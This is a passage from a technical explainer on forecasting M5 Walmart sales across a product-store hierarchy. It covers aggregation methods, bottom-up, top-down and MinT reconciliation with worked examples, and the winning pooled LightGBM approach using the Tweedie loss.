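When sales series are added up, the patterns they share grow in the same way as shared errors. If each product sells 0.2 units more on Saturdays than on other days, and its daily sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the Saturday effect in one series is a fifth of the standard deviation. In the sum of 30,490 such series, the effect is about 6,100 units, while the standard deviation is about 175 if the series are otherwise independent.

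Among the M5 benchmarks, seasonal naive forecasts follow the weekly cycle, but Croston's method forecasts the same amount for each of the 28 days, so adding up its forecasts across series gives the same total for a Tuesday as for a Saturday.

| Level | Naive | Seasonal naive | Croston | Simple exponential smoothing | ES_bu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 1.967 | 0.560 | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.426 |
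| 5 Department | 1.914 | 0.708 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 0.557 |
| 9 Store and department | 1.764 | 0.888 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.728 |
| 10 Product | 1.479 | 1.223 | 1.083 | 1.071 | 1.012 |
| 12 Product and store | 1.253 | 1.176 | 0.926 | 0.932 | 0.915 |

Makridakis and colleagues calculate that the seasonal naive method was 37.8% more accurate than Croston's method at level 1 and 9.7% more accurate at level 9, but 27% less accurate at level 12. Part of that reversal comes from random variation rather than weekly patterns. The seasonal naive method copies a single day's sales, including that day's random variation, while Croston's method averages over many sales. Copying adds little error in the total, where random variation is relatively small, but a lot in a series that jumps between zero and two.

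Two other comparisons better isolate the effect of the weekly pattern. The naive and seasonal naive methods differ only in which past day they copy, and copying the same weekday reduced the error by 72% at level 1 and by 6% at level 12. Simple exponential smoothing and ES_bu both average over past sales, but ES_bu can also include a weekly pattern. ES_bu's error was 54% lower at level 1 and 2% lower at level 12.

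ES_bu forecasts the product-store series without using total sales, yet its forecasts add up to a fairly accurate weekly cycle, so these series do contain some weekly pattern. The pattern estimated for each series is unreliable, but the errors largely cancel when thousands of forecasts are added up.

de Rezende and colleagues took the weekly pattern from totals instead. They divided average sales on each weekday by average sales on all days for every department in every store, and applied the resulting factors to each product there. If a department sells 25% more than usual on Saturdays, a cheese with an underlying level of 0.4 units a day gets a Saturday forecast of 0.5. This assumes that all products in a department follow the same week, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but it avoids estimating seven weekday effects from a series that is mostly zeros. Even the top 50 teams in the Accuracy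 contest did not capture the weekly pattern completely. Makridakis and colleagues found that their errors were larger at weekends, especially at the most detailed levels.

### Adding up sales over days

A forecaster can also reduce the number of zeros by adding up each product's sales over several days. Theodorou and colleagues did this when looking for statistics that distinguish one retail series from another. They calculated hundreds of candidates from daily, weekly and monthly sales, and only ten of the 42 they kept came from the daily figures.

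ADIDA, short for aggregate-disaggregate intermittent demand approach, turns the idea into a forecasting method. The organisers' version has four steps.

1. Calculate the average interval between sales and use it as the length of a block of days.
2. Divide the history into blocks that do not overlap, and add up the sales in each.
3. Forecast the next block with simple exponential smoothing.
4. Divide that forecast by the number of days in the block.

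Suppose the invented product had sold 2 units on day 11, after its sales on days 2 and 8. Twelve days contain three sales, so the blocks are four days long, with totals of 3, 1 and 2. Nine of the twelve daily figures are zero, but no block total is. Starting from an estimate of 2 units per block, smoothing with $a = 0.1$ gives 2.1, then 1.99, then 1.991. Dividing by the four days in a block gives a daily forecast of about 0.50 units.

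The choice of block length is somewhat arbitrary, since short blocks keep many zeros and long blocks blur recent changes. The intermittent multiple aggregation prediction algorithm (iMAPA) removes the need to choose by repeating the procedure for blocks of one day, two days and so on, up to the longest interval between sales. It then converts each forecast to a daily figure and averages them. For the invented product, whose longest interval is six days, it would average six forecasts. The original version of iMAPA selects simple exponential smoothing, Croston's method or SBA for each block length, while the M5 organisers used only simple exponential smoothing.

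In M5, ADIDA scored 0.955 and iMAPA 0.960, which are 1.4% and 0.9% better than the 0.969 for simple exponential smoothing of the daily series. The gains were probably small because exponential smoothing already averages over many days, and using four-day blocks with the same $a$ mostly makes that average change more slowly. Neither method can forecast a weekly pattern, because each spreads its forecast evenly over the days. On total sales, ADIDA scored 0.902, more than twice the error of ES_bu.

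## Bottom-up, top-down and reconciled forecasts

Suppose a chain has two stores, and three models forecast tomorrow's sales as 100 units for the chain, 60 for store A and 50 for store B. The store forecasts sum to 110, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. The chain can keep the store forecasts and replace the total (bottom-up), keep the total and replace the store forecasts (top-down), or adjust all three (reconciliation). The M5 benchmarks included the first two options, and which one did better depended on the forecasting model.

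### The summing matrix

Forecasters write the adding-up rules as a matrix of ones and zeros. Each row stands for one series at any level and each column for one lowest-level series. An entry is 1 if the column's series is part of the row's sum. For the two stores this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{total}\\ \text{store A}\\ \text{store B}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\text{store A}\\ \text{store B}\end{pmatrix}$$

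or $y = Sb$ for short, where $S$ is the summing matrix, $b$ holds the lowest-level series and $y$ holds all of them. Actual sales always satisfy this equation. Forecasts are coherent if they satisfy it too.

The M5 summing matrix has 42,840 rows and 30,490 columns. Each product-store series counts once at each of the twelve levels, so each column contains twelve ones. Only about 366,000 of its 1.3 billion entries are therefore ones, and the rest are zeros.

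Han, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2021), in *Simultaneously Reconciled Quantile Forecasting of Hierarchically Related Time Series*, describe the standard methods with a single equation. If $\hat{y}$ holds the separate forecasts, known as base forecasts, the coherent forecasts are

$$\tilde{y} = SP\hat{y}$$

The matrix $P$ turns the base forecasts into lowest-level forecasts, and $S$ adds these up. The result is coherent whatever $P$ is, so the methods differ only in their choice of $P$.

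### Four ways to make forecasts add up

**Bottom-up** keeps the store forecasts of 60 and 50, and the total becomes 110.

**Top-down** keeps the total of 100. If store A made 52% of recent sales, it gets 52 units and store B gets 48.

**Middle-out** forecasting starts with forecasts at an intermediate level, adds them up for the levels above and splits them by proportions for the levels below. In M5, the 70 store-department series (level 9) would be a natural starting point because every series at levels 1 to 8 is a sum of some of them. Only the product forecasts would then depend on proportions.

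**Least-squares reconciliation** uses all the base forecasts. It looks for the coherent forecasts that are closest to them, which in the example means minimising

$$(T-100)^2 + (A-60)^2 + (B-50)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad T = A + B$$

The solution divides the gap of 10 units equally among the three forecasts. The total rises by 3.3 to 103.3, and the stores fall by 3.3 to 56.7 and 46.7. The matrices for three of the methods are

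$$P_{\text{bottom-up}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{top-down}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.52&0&0\\0.48&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad P_{\text{least squares}}=\frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix}1&2&-1\\1&-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of the last matrix gives store A a forecast of (100 + 2 × 60 − 50) / 3, or 56.7. Store B's forecast has a minus sign because higher expected sales at store B leave less of the total for store A.

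### Weighting forecasts by their reliability

Equal weighting ignores the fact that some forecasts are more reliable than others. Minimum-trace reconciliation, or MinT, takes this into account:

$$\tilde{b} = (S^\top W^{-1} S)^{-1} S^\top W^{-1}\hat{y}$$

Here $\tilde{b}$ holds the reconciled lowest-level forecasts, and $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors. The diagonal entries of $W$ are the error variances of the individual series, and the other entries measure how much the errors of two series move together. If the base forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is known, this formula gives the smallest sum of error variances of any linear method that keeps the forecasts unbiased. Replacing $W$ with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gives the equal weighting used above.

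Suppose the errors are uncorrelated, with variances of 2 for the total, 12 for store A and 6 for store B. Each forecast then changes by a share of the 10-unit gap proportional to its error variance. The total changes by 2/20 of the gap, or 1 unit, and stores A and B change by 6 and 3 units.

| Method | Total | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Bottom-up | 110 | 60 | 50 |
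| Top-down | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Least squares, equal weights | 103.3 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| MinT, with the variances above | 101 | 54 | 47 |

(The least-squares figures are rounded, so they appear not to add up exactly.)

Covariances also affect the result. If the two stores' forecasts tend to be too high on the same days, the error variance of their sum is larger than their separate variances added together, so MinT moves the total even less.

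Wang and Klee (2026), in *Billions-Scale Forecast Reconciliation*, prove that dividing a total by shares is also equivalent to least squares with suitable weights, for a restricted class of problems. In the two-store example, if the total has an error variance of zero and the stores have variances in proportion to their forecasts, least squares keeps the total at 100 and subtracts the 10-unit gap from the store forecasts in the ratio 60 to 50. The stores end up with 54.5 and 45.5 units, the same as if the chain had divided 100 in the ratio of their own forecasts.

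### Bottom-up against top-down in the M5 benchmarks

The organisers ran exponential smoothing and ARIMA both bottom-up and top-down. The table gives the WRMSSE of these forecasts at selected levels, and that of the simple average of the two exponential smoothing forecasts.

| Level | Exponential smoothing, bottom-up | Exponential smoothing, top-down | Average of the two | ARIMA, bottom-up | ARIMA, top-down |
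|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.426 | 0.470 | 0.444 | 0.829 | 0.615 |
| 3 Store | 0.580 | 0.664 | 0.598 | 0.870 | 0.753 |
| 5 Department | 0.557 | 0.640 | 0.587 | 0.905 | 0.768 |
| 9 Store and department | 0.728 | 0.801 | 0.743 | 0.938 | 0.856 |
| 10 Product | 1.012 | 1.029 | 1.008 | 1.048 | 1.027 |
| 11 Product and state | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.969 |
| 12 Product and store | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
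| All levels | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.682 | 0.908 | 0.796 |

Bottom-up was better for exponential smoothing and top-down was better for ARIMA, so M5 does not support a general preference for either direction.

Bottom-up ARIMA probably did poorly on total sales because most of its 30,490 models had little or no weekly pattern. At level 12 it was almost as accurate as bottom-up exponential smoothing (0.917 against 0.915), but on total sales (level 1) its error was nearly twice as large. Its level 1 score of 0.829 is close to those of a moving average (0.891) and Croston's method (0.900), which both forecast the same amount for every day of the week. The organisers' software chose each ARIMA model with a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. In a series that is mostly zeros, a weekly term improves the fit so little that the penalty can easily outweigh the gain. The weekly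 cycle is obvious in total sales, so an ARIMA model fitted to that series can pick it up.

The software chose the exponential smoothing models in a similar way, but the sum of their forecasts had a much clearer weekly cycle. The scores do not show why the two procedures differed. A different ARIMA program might have kept more of the weekly pattern and reversed the result. Top-down ARIMA was not a strong method either, scoring 0.615 on total sales, worse than the 0.560 for copying sales from the same weekday of the last known week.

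With exponential smoothing, top-down did worse than bottom-up partly because it divides the total using fixed shares, so every forecast in the hierarchy rises and falls by the same percentage from one day to the next. This is inaccurate if some stores are busier at weekends than others, or if one department is growing faster than the rest. Consistent with this, top-down trailed bottom-up by 0.036 to 0.052 at the levels that involve only the total, states and categories, and by 0.073 to 0.084 at the five levels that split sales by store or department without going down to products.

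Bottom-up was also slightly better on total sales, which top-down forecasts directly. This comparison covers only one series over 28 days, so it is weak evidence that adding up 30,490 forecasts generally predicts a total better than forecasting it directly. *The Nixtlaverse* does support the overall bottom-up score, since its own version of exponential smoothing, which used different software, scored 0.673.

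At level 12 the two directions tied at 0.915. A single model of total sales, divided by recent shares, was as accurate there as a separate model for each series. This is less surprising once the top-down forecast is written out:

$$\text{product forecast} = \frac{\text{product's sales in the last 28 days}}{\text{total sales in the last 28 days}} \times \text{forecast of total sales}$$

A product's forecast is its average daily sales over 28 days, multiplied by the ratio of forecast total sales to their recent average. A cheese that sold 14 units in 28 days averages 0.5 a day, so its forecast is 0.6 for a Saturday when forecast total sales are 20% above their recent average. A moving average with the chain's weekly pattern is a sensible forecast for a sparse series, but a product that sold nothing in those 28 days gets a forecast of zero for the whole month.

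Better information about total sales can offset some of the accuracy lost when a forecast of the total is divided among lower levels. ESX, the top-down method that adds SNAP days and special events, scored 0.350 on total sales, well ahead of the 0.426 for bottom-up exponential smoothing. It also did better for states and categories, but it did worse at the other nine levels and slightly worse overall, scoring 0.679 against 0.671.

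### Averaging the two directions

An average of coherent forecasts is also coherent. If bottom-up gives 60 and 50 units for the two stores and 110 for their total, and top-down gives 52, 48 and 100, the averages are 56, 49 and 105, which still add up.

The average of the two exponential smoothing forecasts was better than both at levels 10 to 12. At levels 1 to 9 it fell between them, and its overall score of 0.682 was worse than bottom-up's 0.671. The organisers' preprint nevertheless says that the combination "outperformed both top-down and bottom-up", although on the official score it outperformed only top-down.

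The claim does hold for another measure in the same preprint. Makridakis and colleagues also ranked the 24 benchmarks on each series and averaged the ranks, and the mixture had a better average rank than bottom-up. This average counts every series equally, and more than 99% of the series are at levels 10 to 12, where the mixture was best. A retailer that cares mainly about individual products would therefore have a small reason to average bottom-up and top-down forecasts, but one that cares equally about all twelve levels would have done better with bottom-up alone.

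### Why formal reconciliation failed for many teams

Neither bottom-up nor top-down forecasting uses all the information in the hierarchy. In the M5, different teams were best at different levels. Makridakis and colleagues calculate that combining the best team's forecasts at each level would have scored 0.508, 2.3% better than the winner. But these forecasts would not have been coherent, and nobody could have known in advance which teams to choose. A plain average of the five entries involved scored 0.510 and is coherent without further work.

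Makridakis and colleagues report that many teams tried to apply well-known reconciliation methods and failed. They suggest the probable causes were the size of the data set, the complexity of the hierarchy, the need for non-negative forecasts and the amount of computation required.

The number of series is a serious obstacle for full MinT, which needs the inverse of an error-covariance matrix covering all 42,840 of them. That matrix has more than 900 million distinct entries to estimate, and the teams had fewer than 2,000 days of data. A covariance matrix calculated directly from so few days has no inverse.

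Forecasters can get around this in several ways. They can shrink the matrix, reducing the estimated covariances towards zero until an inverse exists. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* uses shrinkage only for hierarchies of at most 6,000 series. Forecasters can also ignore the covariances and keep only the 42,840 variances, but this loses the information about which errors move together.

Computing time is another problem. Han and colleagues point out that the computation needed for standard reconciliation grows with the cube of the number of series, so ten times as many series require about 1,000 times as much computation. M5 also required forecasts for 28 days, and a team that wanted to test its method on earlier periods had to repeat the process for each period.

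Reconciliation can produce negative sales forecasts even in small hierarchies. Suppose the base forecasts are 100 for the total, 110 for store A and 2 for store B. The gap is 12 units, so equal weighting raises the total by 4 and lowers each store's forecast by 4, which gives 104, 106 and −2. If the chain replaces the −2 with zero, the stores add up to 106 instead of the reconciled total of 104. In M5, where a typical product sells less than one unit a day in each store, a small downward adjustment could push thousands of forecasts below zero. Replacing them all with zero would raise every total above its reconciled value. Some reconciliation methods keep forecasts from going negative, but they need more computation.

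The runner-up avoided these calculations with top-down alignment, which tunes the lowest-level model until its sum matches a separate forecast of the total.

### Reconciling all 42,840 series

Later researchers have reconciled the full M5 hierarchy by storing only the non-zero entries of the summing matrix. *The Nixtlaverse* compares this with ordinary storage, which needs 9.7 GiB of memory for the matrix alone. In its tests, both ordinary versions ran out of memory and the operating system stopped them. With the compact version, MinT took about three minutes, using variances but no covariances. It still needed up to 43.6 GiB of memory, mostly for the sales history and fitted values of every series.

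The paper applied it to two sets of base forecasts, one from exponential smoothing and one from an untuned LightGBM model. Accuracy is measured by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's average absolute error by the past error of a seasonal naive forecast, so lower values are better. The all-series figures are unweighted averages, so the product series dominate them.

| Forecasts | Exponential smoothing, all series | Exponential smoothing, total sales | LightGBM, all series | LightGBM, total sales |
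|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.031 | 0.653 | 1.476 | 2.163 |
| Bottom-up | 1.029 | 0.677 | 1.653 | 1.723 |
| MinT, variances only | 1.033 | 0.672 | 1.321 | 0.605 |

Reconciliation hardly changed the exponential smoothing forecasts, which nearly added up already. The largest gap between a forecast and the sum of its parts was 1,051 units, compared with 18,071 for LightGBM. MinT reconciliation cut LightGBM's error on total sales by 72%. Much of this gain came from correcting a poor model, however, and LightGBM's average error over all series remained higher than that of exponential smoothing.

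Reconciliation can also make good forecasts worse. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* reports a WRMSSE of 0.697 on M5 for a tuned LightGBM model when its product-store forecasts were added up. Reconciling those forecasts with exponential smoothing forecasts for the higher levels raised the error to 0.813. The same step made LightGBM less accurate on eight of the study's nine data sets. The exponential smoothing forecasts did not use prices or promotions, so they may have had little to add. In theory, MinT should give poor forecasts little weight, but it can do so only if the estimated variances reflect how large the errors will be over the next four weeks.

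These scores are averages over several earlier test periods, so they cannot be compared with the official standings. On the official test days, the tuned LightGBM model scored 0.551 with plain bottom-up addition. That would have placed it between twelfth and fifteenth in the competition, though its developers could already see the test sales.

The number of series is no longer a barrier in itself. Wang and Klee solved least-squares reconciliation problems with more than four billion forecast values. Full MinT remains harder because it needs enough data to estimate the covariances of the forecast errors, and faster computers do not provide that data.

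### Models that learn several levels at once

Another approach is to build the hierarchy into the forecasting model. The most obvious way is to use one pooled model to forecast every level directly, but this can fail badly with decision trees. A tree predicts an average of past cases, so a model made of trees cannot forecast far beyond the values in its training data. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) demonstrates this with monthly M5 sales, where the grand total is 113 times as large as the largest single series in the training data. A LightGBM model's forecast of the total was too small by a factor of 496. Four corrections together reduced its average percentage error from 99.8% to 14.1%. Bottom-up addition avoids the problem because the model only has to forecast series of the size it was trained on.

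Some researchers change the quantity that the model minimises in training. Han and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary forecast error:

$$\text{loss} = \text{forecast error} + \lambda\,(\text{forecast of the total} - \text{sum of the parts' forecasts})^2$$

For the two stores, the gap of 10 units adds a penalty of $100\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the forecasts closer to adding up but doesn't force them to add up exactly.

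*Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale* (2023) instead trains a LightGBM model on a loss that includes errors at the higher levels. Suppose a model's forecasts are 6 units too high for both stores. The squared errors are 36 for each store and 144 for the total, for a sum of 216. If one forecast is 6 too high and the other 6 too low, the total has no error and the sum is only 72. An ordinary squared-error loss for the stores would be 72 in both cases. The hierarchical loss penalises errors in the same direction more heavily than errors that cancel when forecasts are added up. The model still forecasts only the lowest level, so its forecasts are coherent.

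Salatiello, Birr and Kunz (2025), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding*, use a hierarchy of time, in which days add up to weeks. Their neural network has two main parts:

1. The first part forecasts a product's average daily sales in each of the next four weeks.
2. The second part receives these averages and forecasts how far each day will be above or below its week's average.
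3. The network shifts the second part's output so that the differences within each week sum to zero.
4. It adds the weekly averages and the daily differences to get the daily forecasts.

If the weekly average is 10 units and the daily differences are −2, −2, −1, −1, 0, 4 and 2, the forecasts run from 8 units on the first two days to 14 on the sixth. The differences sum to zero, so the daily forecasts always agree with the weekly one.

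On M5 this network scored a WRMSSE of 0.620, compared with 0.672 for a network of similar size that was not divided into two parts. The best earlier neural network in the comparison scored 0.640. All three scores come from days close to the competition's validation period, so they do not show how the network would have ranked against the winner, which scored 0.520. The comparison suggests that separating a week's level from its daily pattern helps, even when forecasts are scored across a hierarchy of products and stores that the network was not designed around.

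Top-down methods have improved as well. Zambon, Azzimonti and Corani (2026), in *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down*, use exponential smoothing to forecast only about 0.3% of the series, all highly aggregated. They reconcile these forecasts and simulate many possible values for each. They then divide every simulated value at random among the series below it, instead of using fixed shares. If two products together sell 3 units in one simulation, the split can be 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0. The probability of each split depends on how much the two products have sold in the past and how far their sales have moved together.

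The product forecasts in each simulation are non-negative whole numbers that add up to the simulated total. This removes two of the difficulties M5 teams had with reconciliation. The whole calculation takes about five minutes on a laptop. Zambon and colleagues tested the method under the rules of the M5 Uncertainty contest, which scored ranges of likely sales, and calculate that it would have come 11th of 892 teams. They report no WRMSSE, so the result is not directly comparable with scores from the Accuracy contest.

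## The winning method: models trained on pooled series and averaged

YeonJun In won M5 by forecasting every product-store series with six LightGBM models and averaging the six forecasts. (The organisers' first account of the contest spells the surname Im.) The method does not forecast total sales separately or split a total among the series. *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022) describes the training as partial pooling because each model learns from a group of related series, rather than from one series or all 30,490.

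### Pooling is different from aggregation

Pooling and aggregation both bring many series together, so it is easy to confuse them. Suppose a store sells two products over three days.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shampoo | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Aggregation replaces the six product figures with the three sums, so anyone who forecasts the sum then has to divide the forecast between soap and shampoo. Pooling keeps all six figures in one table, where each row holds one product's sales on one day, along with details such as its price and the weekday. A model trained on that table forecasts soap and shampoo separately, so its forecasts don't have to be divided.

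In the winning method, each row of training data was one product in one store on one day. The forecasts became totals only when the organisers added them up. (The second- and fifth-placed teams did adjust their product forecasts to fit figures for larger groups.)

Aggregated sales can still enter a pooled model as inputs. *Kaggle M5 competition*, by the Kaggle user btrotta, describes an entry that finished in the top 4%. Its inputs included a product's average sales across all stores and its department's average sales in the store, because these averages are less noisy than the sales of one product in one store. The model still forecast sales for a single product in a single store. Other teams did well without using the hierarchy. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes one such method, which reached the gold-medal range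 in both M5 contests.

### The 220 models

The winner grouped the product-store series in three ways and trained two models for each group, one recursive and one direct.

| Grouping | Groups | Average number of series in a group | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 10 | 3,049 | 20 |
| Store and category | 30 | 1,016 | 60 |
| Store and department | 70 | 436 | 140 |
| Total | 110 | | 220 |

A large group gives a model more examples of rare situations, such as a price cut in the week before a holiday. A small group contains products that sell more alike, so the model is less likely to apply a pattern in cereal sales to light bulbs. Every product-store series belongs to one group of each size, and the average of its six forecasts draws on all three.

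*Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* (Wellens, Udenio and Boute, 2021) traces much of the design to another competitor's public Kaggle notebook, which trained one recursive LightGBM model per store. The winner used this notebook with small changes and added five variants, which differed in their settings, inputs and training series. The 220 models contain 660,000 decision trees, an average of 3,000 each.

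The inputs fall into a few groups:

- **Identifiers**, such as the product and its department.
- **Calendar information**, such as the weekday, the month, special events and SNAP days.
- **Prices.**
- **Past sales**, both as individual daily figures and as averages over recent periods.

Most of the leading teams whose methods are known also used LightGBM. According to Packt's *Examining the 4th place solution’s ideas from Monsaraida*, competitors chose it for its speed and low memory use. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds that it handles missing values and categorical data and doesn't need rescaled inputs. It also works well with its default settings. One LightGBM entry finished 59th with very little work on the inputs. None of the top teams reported changing the LightGBM code, and Januschowski and colleagues think the inputs, settings and averaging decided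 the ranking.

The method needs a lot of computing. Wellens and colleagues found that training one of the store models took 10 to 20 minutes on a powerful server. At the same rate of 22 models per store, Walmart's 10,500 stores would need 231,000 models, even if each store sold only 3,049 products.

### Recursive and direct forecasts

Recent sales are useful for forecasting, but when forecasting 28 days ahead, they are unavailable for most of those days. The M5 test period began on Monday 23 May 2016. A model that uses the previous day's sales can forecast 23 May from the known figure for 22 May, but to forecast 24 May it needs the sales for 23 May, which are not yet known.

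A **recursive** model uses its own forecasts to fill the gap. It forecasts 23 May, treats the result as actual sales, forecasts 24 May, and continues this way to 19 June. By the last day, the previous 27 daily figures are all forecasts.

A **direct** model uses only sales from before the forecast period. If one model covers all 28 days, the simplest rule is to use only sales from at least 28 days before the day being forecast, since those are available for every day. The forecast for 23 May therefore leaves out the most recent four weeks of sales.

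The danger of recursion is that errors accumulate. Suppose a model adds an error of 0.01 units each day and carries over 80% of the previous day's error. After $k$ days the error is

$$0.01\,(1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots + 0.8^{k-1})$$

which approaches 0.05 units. In a single series this is negligible. If all 30,490 forecasts drift in the same direction, however, the error in total sales grows from about 305 units on the first day to more than 1,500. This may be one reason why the pooled model of Ma and Fildes did so much better on total sales when they removed recent sales from its inputs.

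btrotta avoided recursion by training a separate direct model for each of the 28 days. The model for three days ahead used sales up to three days before the target date, the model for four days ahead used sales up to four days before, and so on. After reading a discussion on the Kaggle forum, btrotta had concluded that recursive models did well on the training period only by coincidence. The winner's tests gave a more mixed picture. Makridakis and colleagues report that the recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable from one test period to another, so the winner combined both kinds.

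### The Tweedie loss

During training, LightGBM adds trees that reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the forecasts fit past sales. The winner used the Tweedie loss, which comes from a family of probability distributions suited to data with many zeros. Such a distribution can describe total sales as the sum of a random number of purchases, each of random size, so sales are exactly zero when there are no purchases.

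For one day with sales $y$ and forecast $\mu$, the loss is

$$L(y,\mu) = -\frac{y\,\mu^{1-p}}{1-p} + \frac{\mu^{2-p}}{2-p}, \qquad 1<p<2$$

The setting $p$ controls how fast the variance of sales rises with their mean, since a Tweedie distribution has a variance proportional to $\mu^p$. With $p = 1.5$ the formula simplifies to

$$L(y,\mu) = 2\left(\frac{y}{\sqrt{\mu}} + \sqrt{\mu}\right)$$

The product in the earlier example averages 0.5 units a day, with no sales on seven days out of ten, one unit on two days and three units on one day.

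| Forecast for every day | Average Tweedie loss |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.92 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 (the mean) | 2.83 |
| 1 | 3.00 |

The Tweedie loss, like squared error, is lowest when the forecast is the mean, which is the quantity that M5 scored. It heavily penalises a forecast close to zero if the product sells, because $y/\sqrt{\mu}$ becomes very large. LightGBM forecasts the logarithm of $\mu$ and converts it back, so its forecasts can't be negative.

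The Tweedie loss also suits pooled models because it limits the influence of high-volume products. Under plain squared error, a few fast sellers could dominate the training of a store's model. For small errors, the Tweedie loss is roughly the squared error divided by the expected variance. With $p = 1.5$, a product that sells 100 times as much as another should have 1,000 times the variance.

A Tweedie distribution only approximates unit sales, since it allows fractional sales, but this matters little when the aim is to forecast an average. Januschowski and colleagues write that M5 contestants found the Tweedie loss particularly effective, though the leading entries differed in too many other ways to tell how much it contributed. It was not essential for a good result, since btrotta used squared error and the fifth-placed team used a loss based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model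 for counts.

### One product through the procedure

Suppose a store in Texas sells a brand of dish soap in the first of the two Household departments. The product and the forecasts are invented, but the group sizes are real. Forecasting the soap's sales for Saturday 28 May 2016 takes five steps.

1. **Find the groups.** The soap is one of 3,049 products in the store, 1,047 in the store's Household category and 532 in its department. Each group has a recursive and a direct model, so six of the 220 models apply.
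2. **Train the models.** With up to 1,941 days per product, the three groups have at most 5.9 million, 2.0 million and 1.0 million rows. The real numbers are lower because many products went on sale later.
3. **Collect the inputs.** All six models receive the soap's price and the fact that 28 May is a Saturday two days before Memorial Day. The direct models also receive sales from before the test period. The recursive models first forecast Monday to Friday and then use those five forecasts as if they were sales.
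4. **Make six forecasts.** Each model adds up the outputs of its trees to get the logarithm of the forecast. A sum of −0.65, for example, gives a forecast of $e^{-0.65}$, or 0.52 units.
5. **Average them.** All six forecasts have equal weight.

| Model trained on | Recursive | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| The store | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Household products in the store | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| The department in the store | 0.55 | 0.47 |

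The average, 0.48 units, is the entry's forecast for the soap on that Saturday. No step uses a forecast for the store, the department or the whole chain.

### How the winner and other teams tested their models

The winner tested models on the last four 28-day periods with known sales, and calculated both the average error over the four periods and its standard deviation. Suppose two models had these scores:

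| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

Model A has the better average, but model B is a safer choice for a contest that scores a single month. The winner used the same test to look for a combination of models that was both accurate and stable. However, four periods give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Without period 3, model A would look better and nearly as stable.

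Makridakis and colleagues report that the top four teams and most of the top 50 tested their models on at least the last four 28-day periods. The third-placed team used fourteen periods and the fourth-placed team used five. The fifth-placed team instead tested on 500 randomly chosen days.

Many other teams had trouble choosing among their own forecasts. For each benchmark, the table shows how many teams beat it with their final choice and how many beat it with any of their submissions.

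| Benchmark | Final choice beat it | At least one submission beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2,666 | 3,510 |
| Seasonal naive | 1,972 | 2,685 |
| ES_bu | 415 | 672 |

The organisers think misleading validation scores were probably the cause. But the gap overstates how much better the teams could have chosen, because a team that submits dozens of forecasts can beat a benchmark with one of them by luck, and no validation method could have identified that submission in advance.

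*Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks* argues that the careful choice of validation periods and the diversity of the models were the most important reasons for its team's result.

### The third and fourth places

Yunho Jeon and Sihyeon Seong, who placed third, used neural networks instead of trees. Their method builds on DeepAR, a recurrent network that reads a series day by day and carries forward a summary of earlier days. Like the winner's recursive models, it uses its own forecasts as inputs once the known sales run out.

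In ordinary training the network always receives actual past sales, but when it forecasts four weeks ahead it receives mostly its own output. To address this mismatch, Jeon and Seong (2022), in *Robust recurrent network model for intermittent time-series forecasting*, drew random values from the network's predicted distribution during training and used them as the past inputs instead of actual sales. The network therefore learned to forecast from the kind of imperfect inputs it would have during the test. The team also had to write its own version of the Tweedie loss because the standard forecasting packages for neural networks did not offer it.

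The final forecast was an equally weighted average of the forecasts from 43 networks, each with about 100 inputs. The networks came from 12 models that the team trained. It saved several versions of each model late in training and kept those that did best in its tests.

Masanori Miyahara, who finished fourth, used 40 LightGBM models, all of them direct, with one for each week of the forecast period in each store. Separate weekly models reduce the main disadvantage of direct forecasting, because the first week's model can use sales from seven days earlier and only the fourth week's has to go back 28 days. The inputs and the loss were similar to the winner's, and Miyahara did not tune the training settings. Price-related inputs were particularly useful.

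| Level | First place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Total | 0.199 | 0.236 | 0.254 |
| 3 Store | 0.400 | 0.421 | 0.418 |
| 5 Department | 0.365 | 0.397 | 0.377 |
| 9 Store and department | 0.573 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
| 10 Product | 0.966 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| 12 Product and store | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.886 |
| All levels | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

The third-placed networks were more accurate than the winner's trees at all three product levels. Miyahara's fourth-placed method was about as accurate as the winner's at those levels, so the winner's whole lead over it came from levels 1 to 9. Miyahara used a single model for each forecast and still beat ES_bu by 20.1%, compared with the winner's 22.4%. Most of the winner's gain was therefore available without averaging six models.

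### Whether pooling explains the gain

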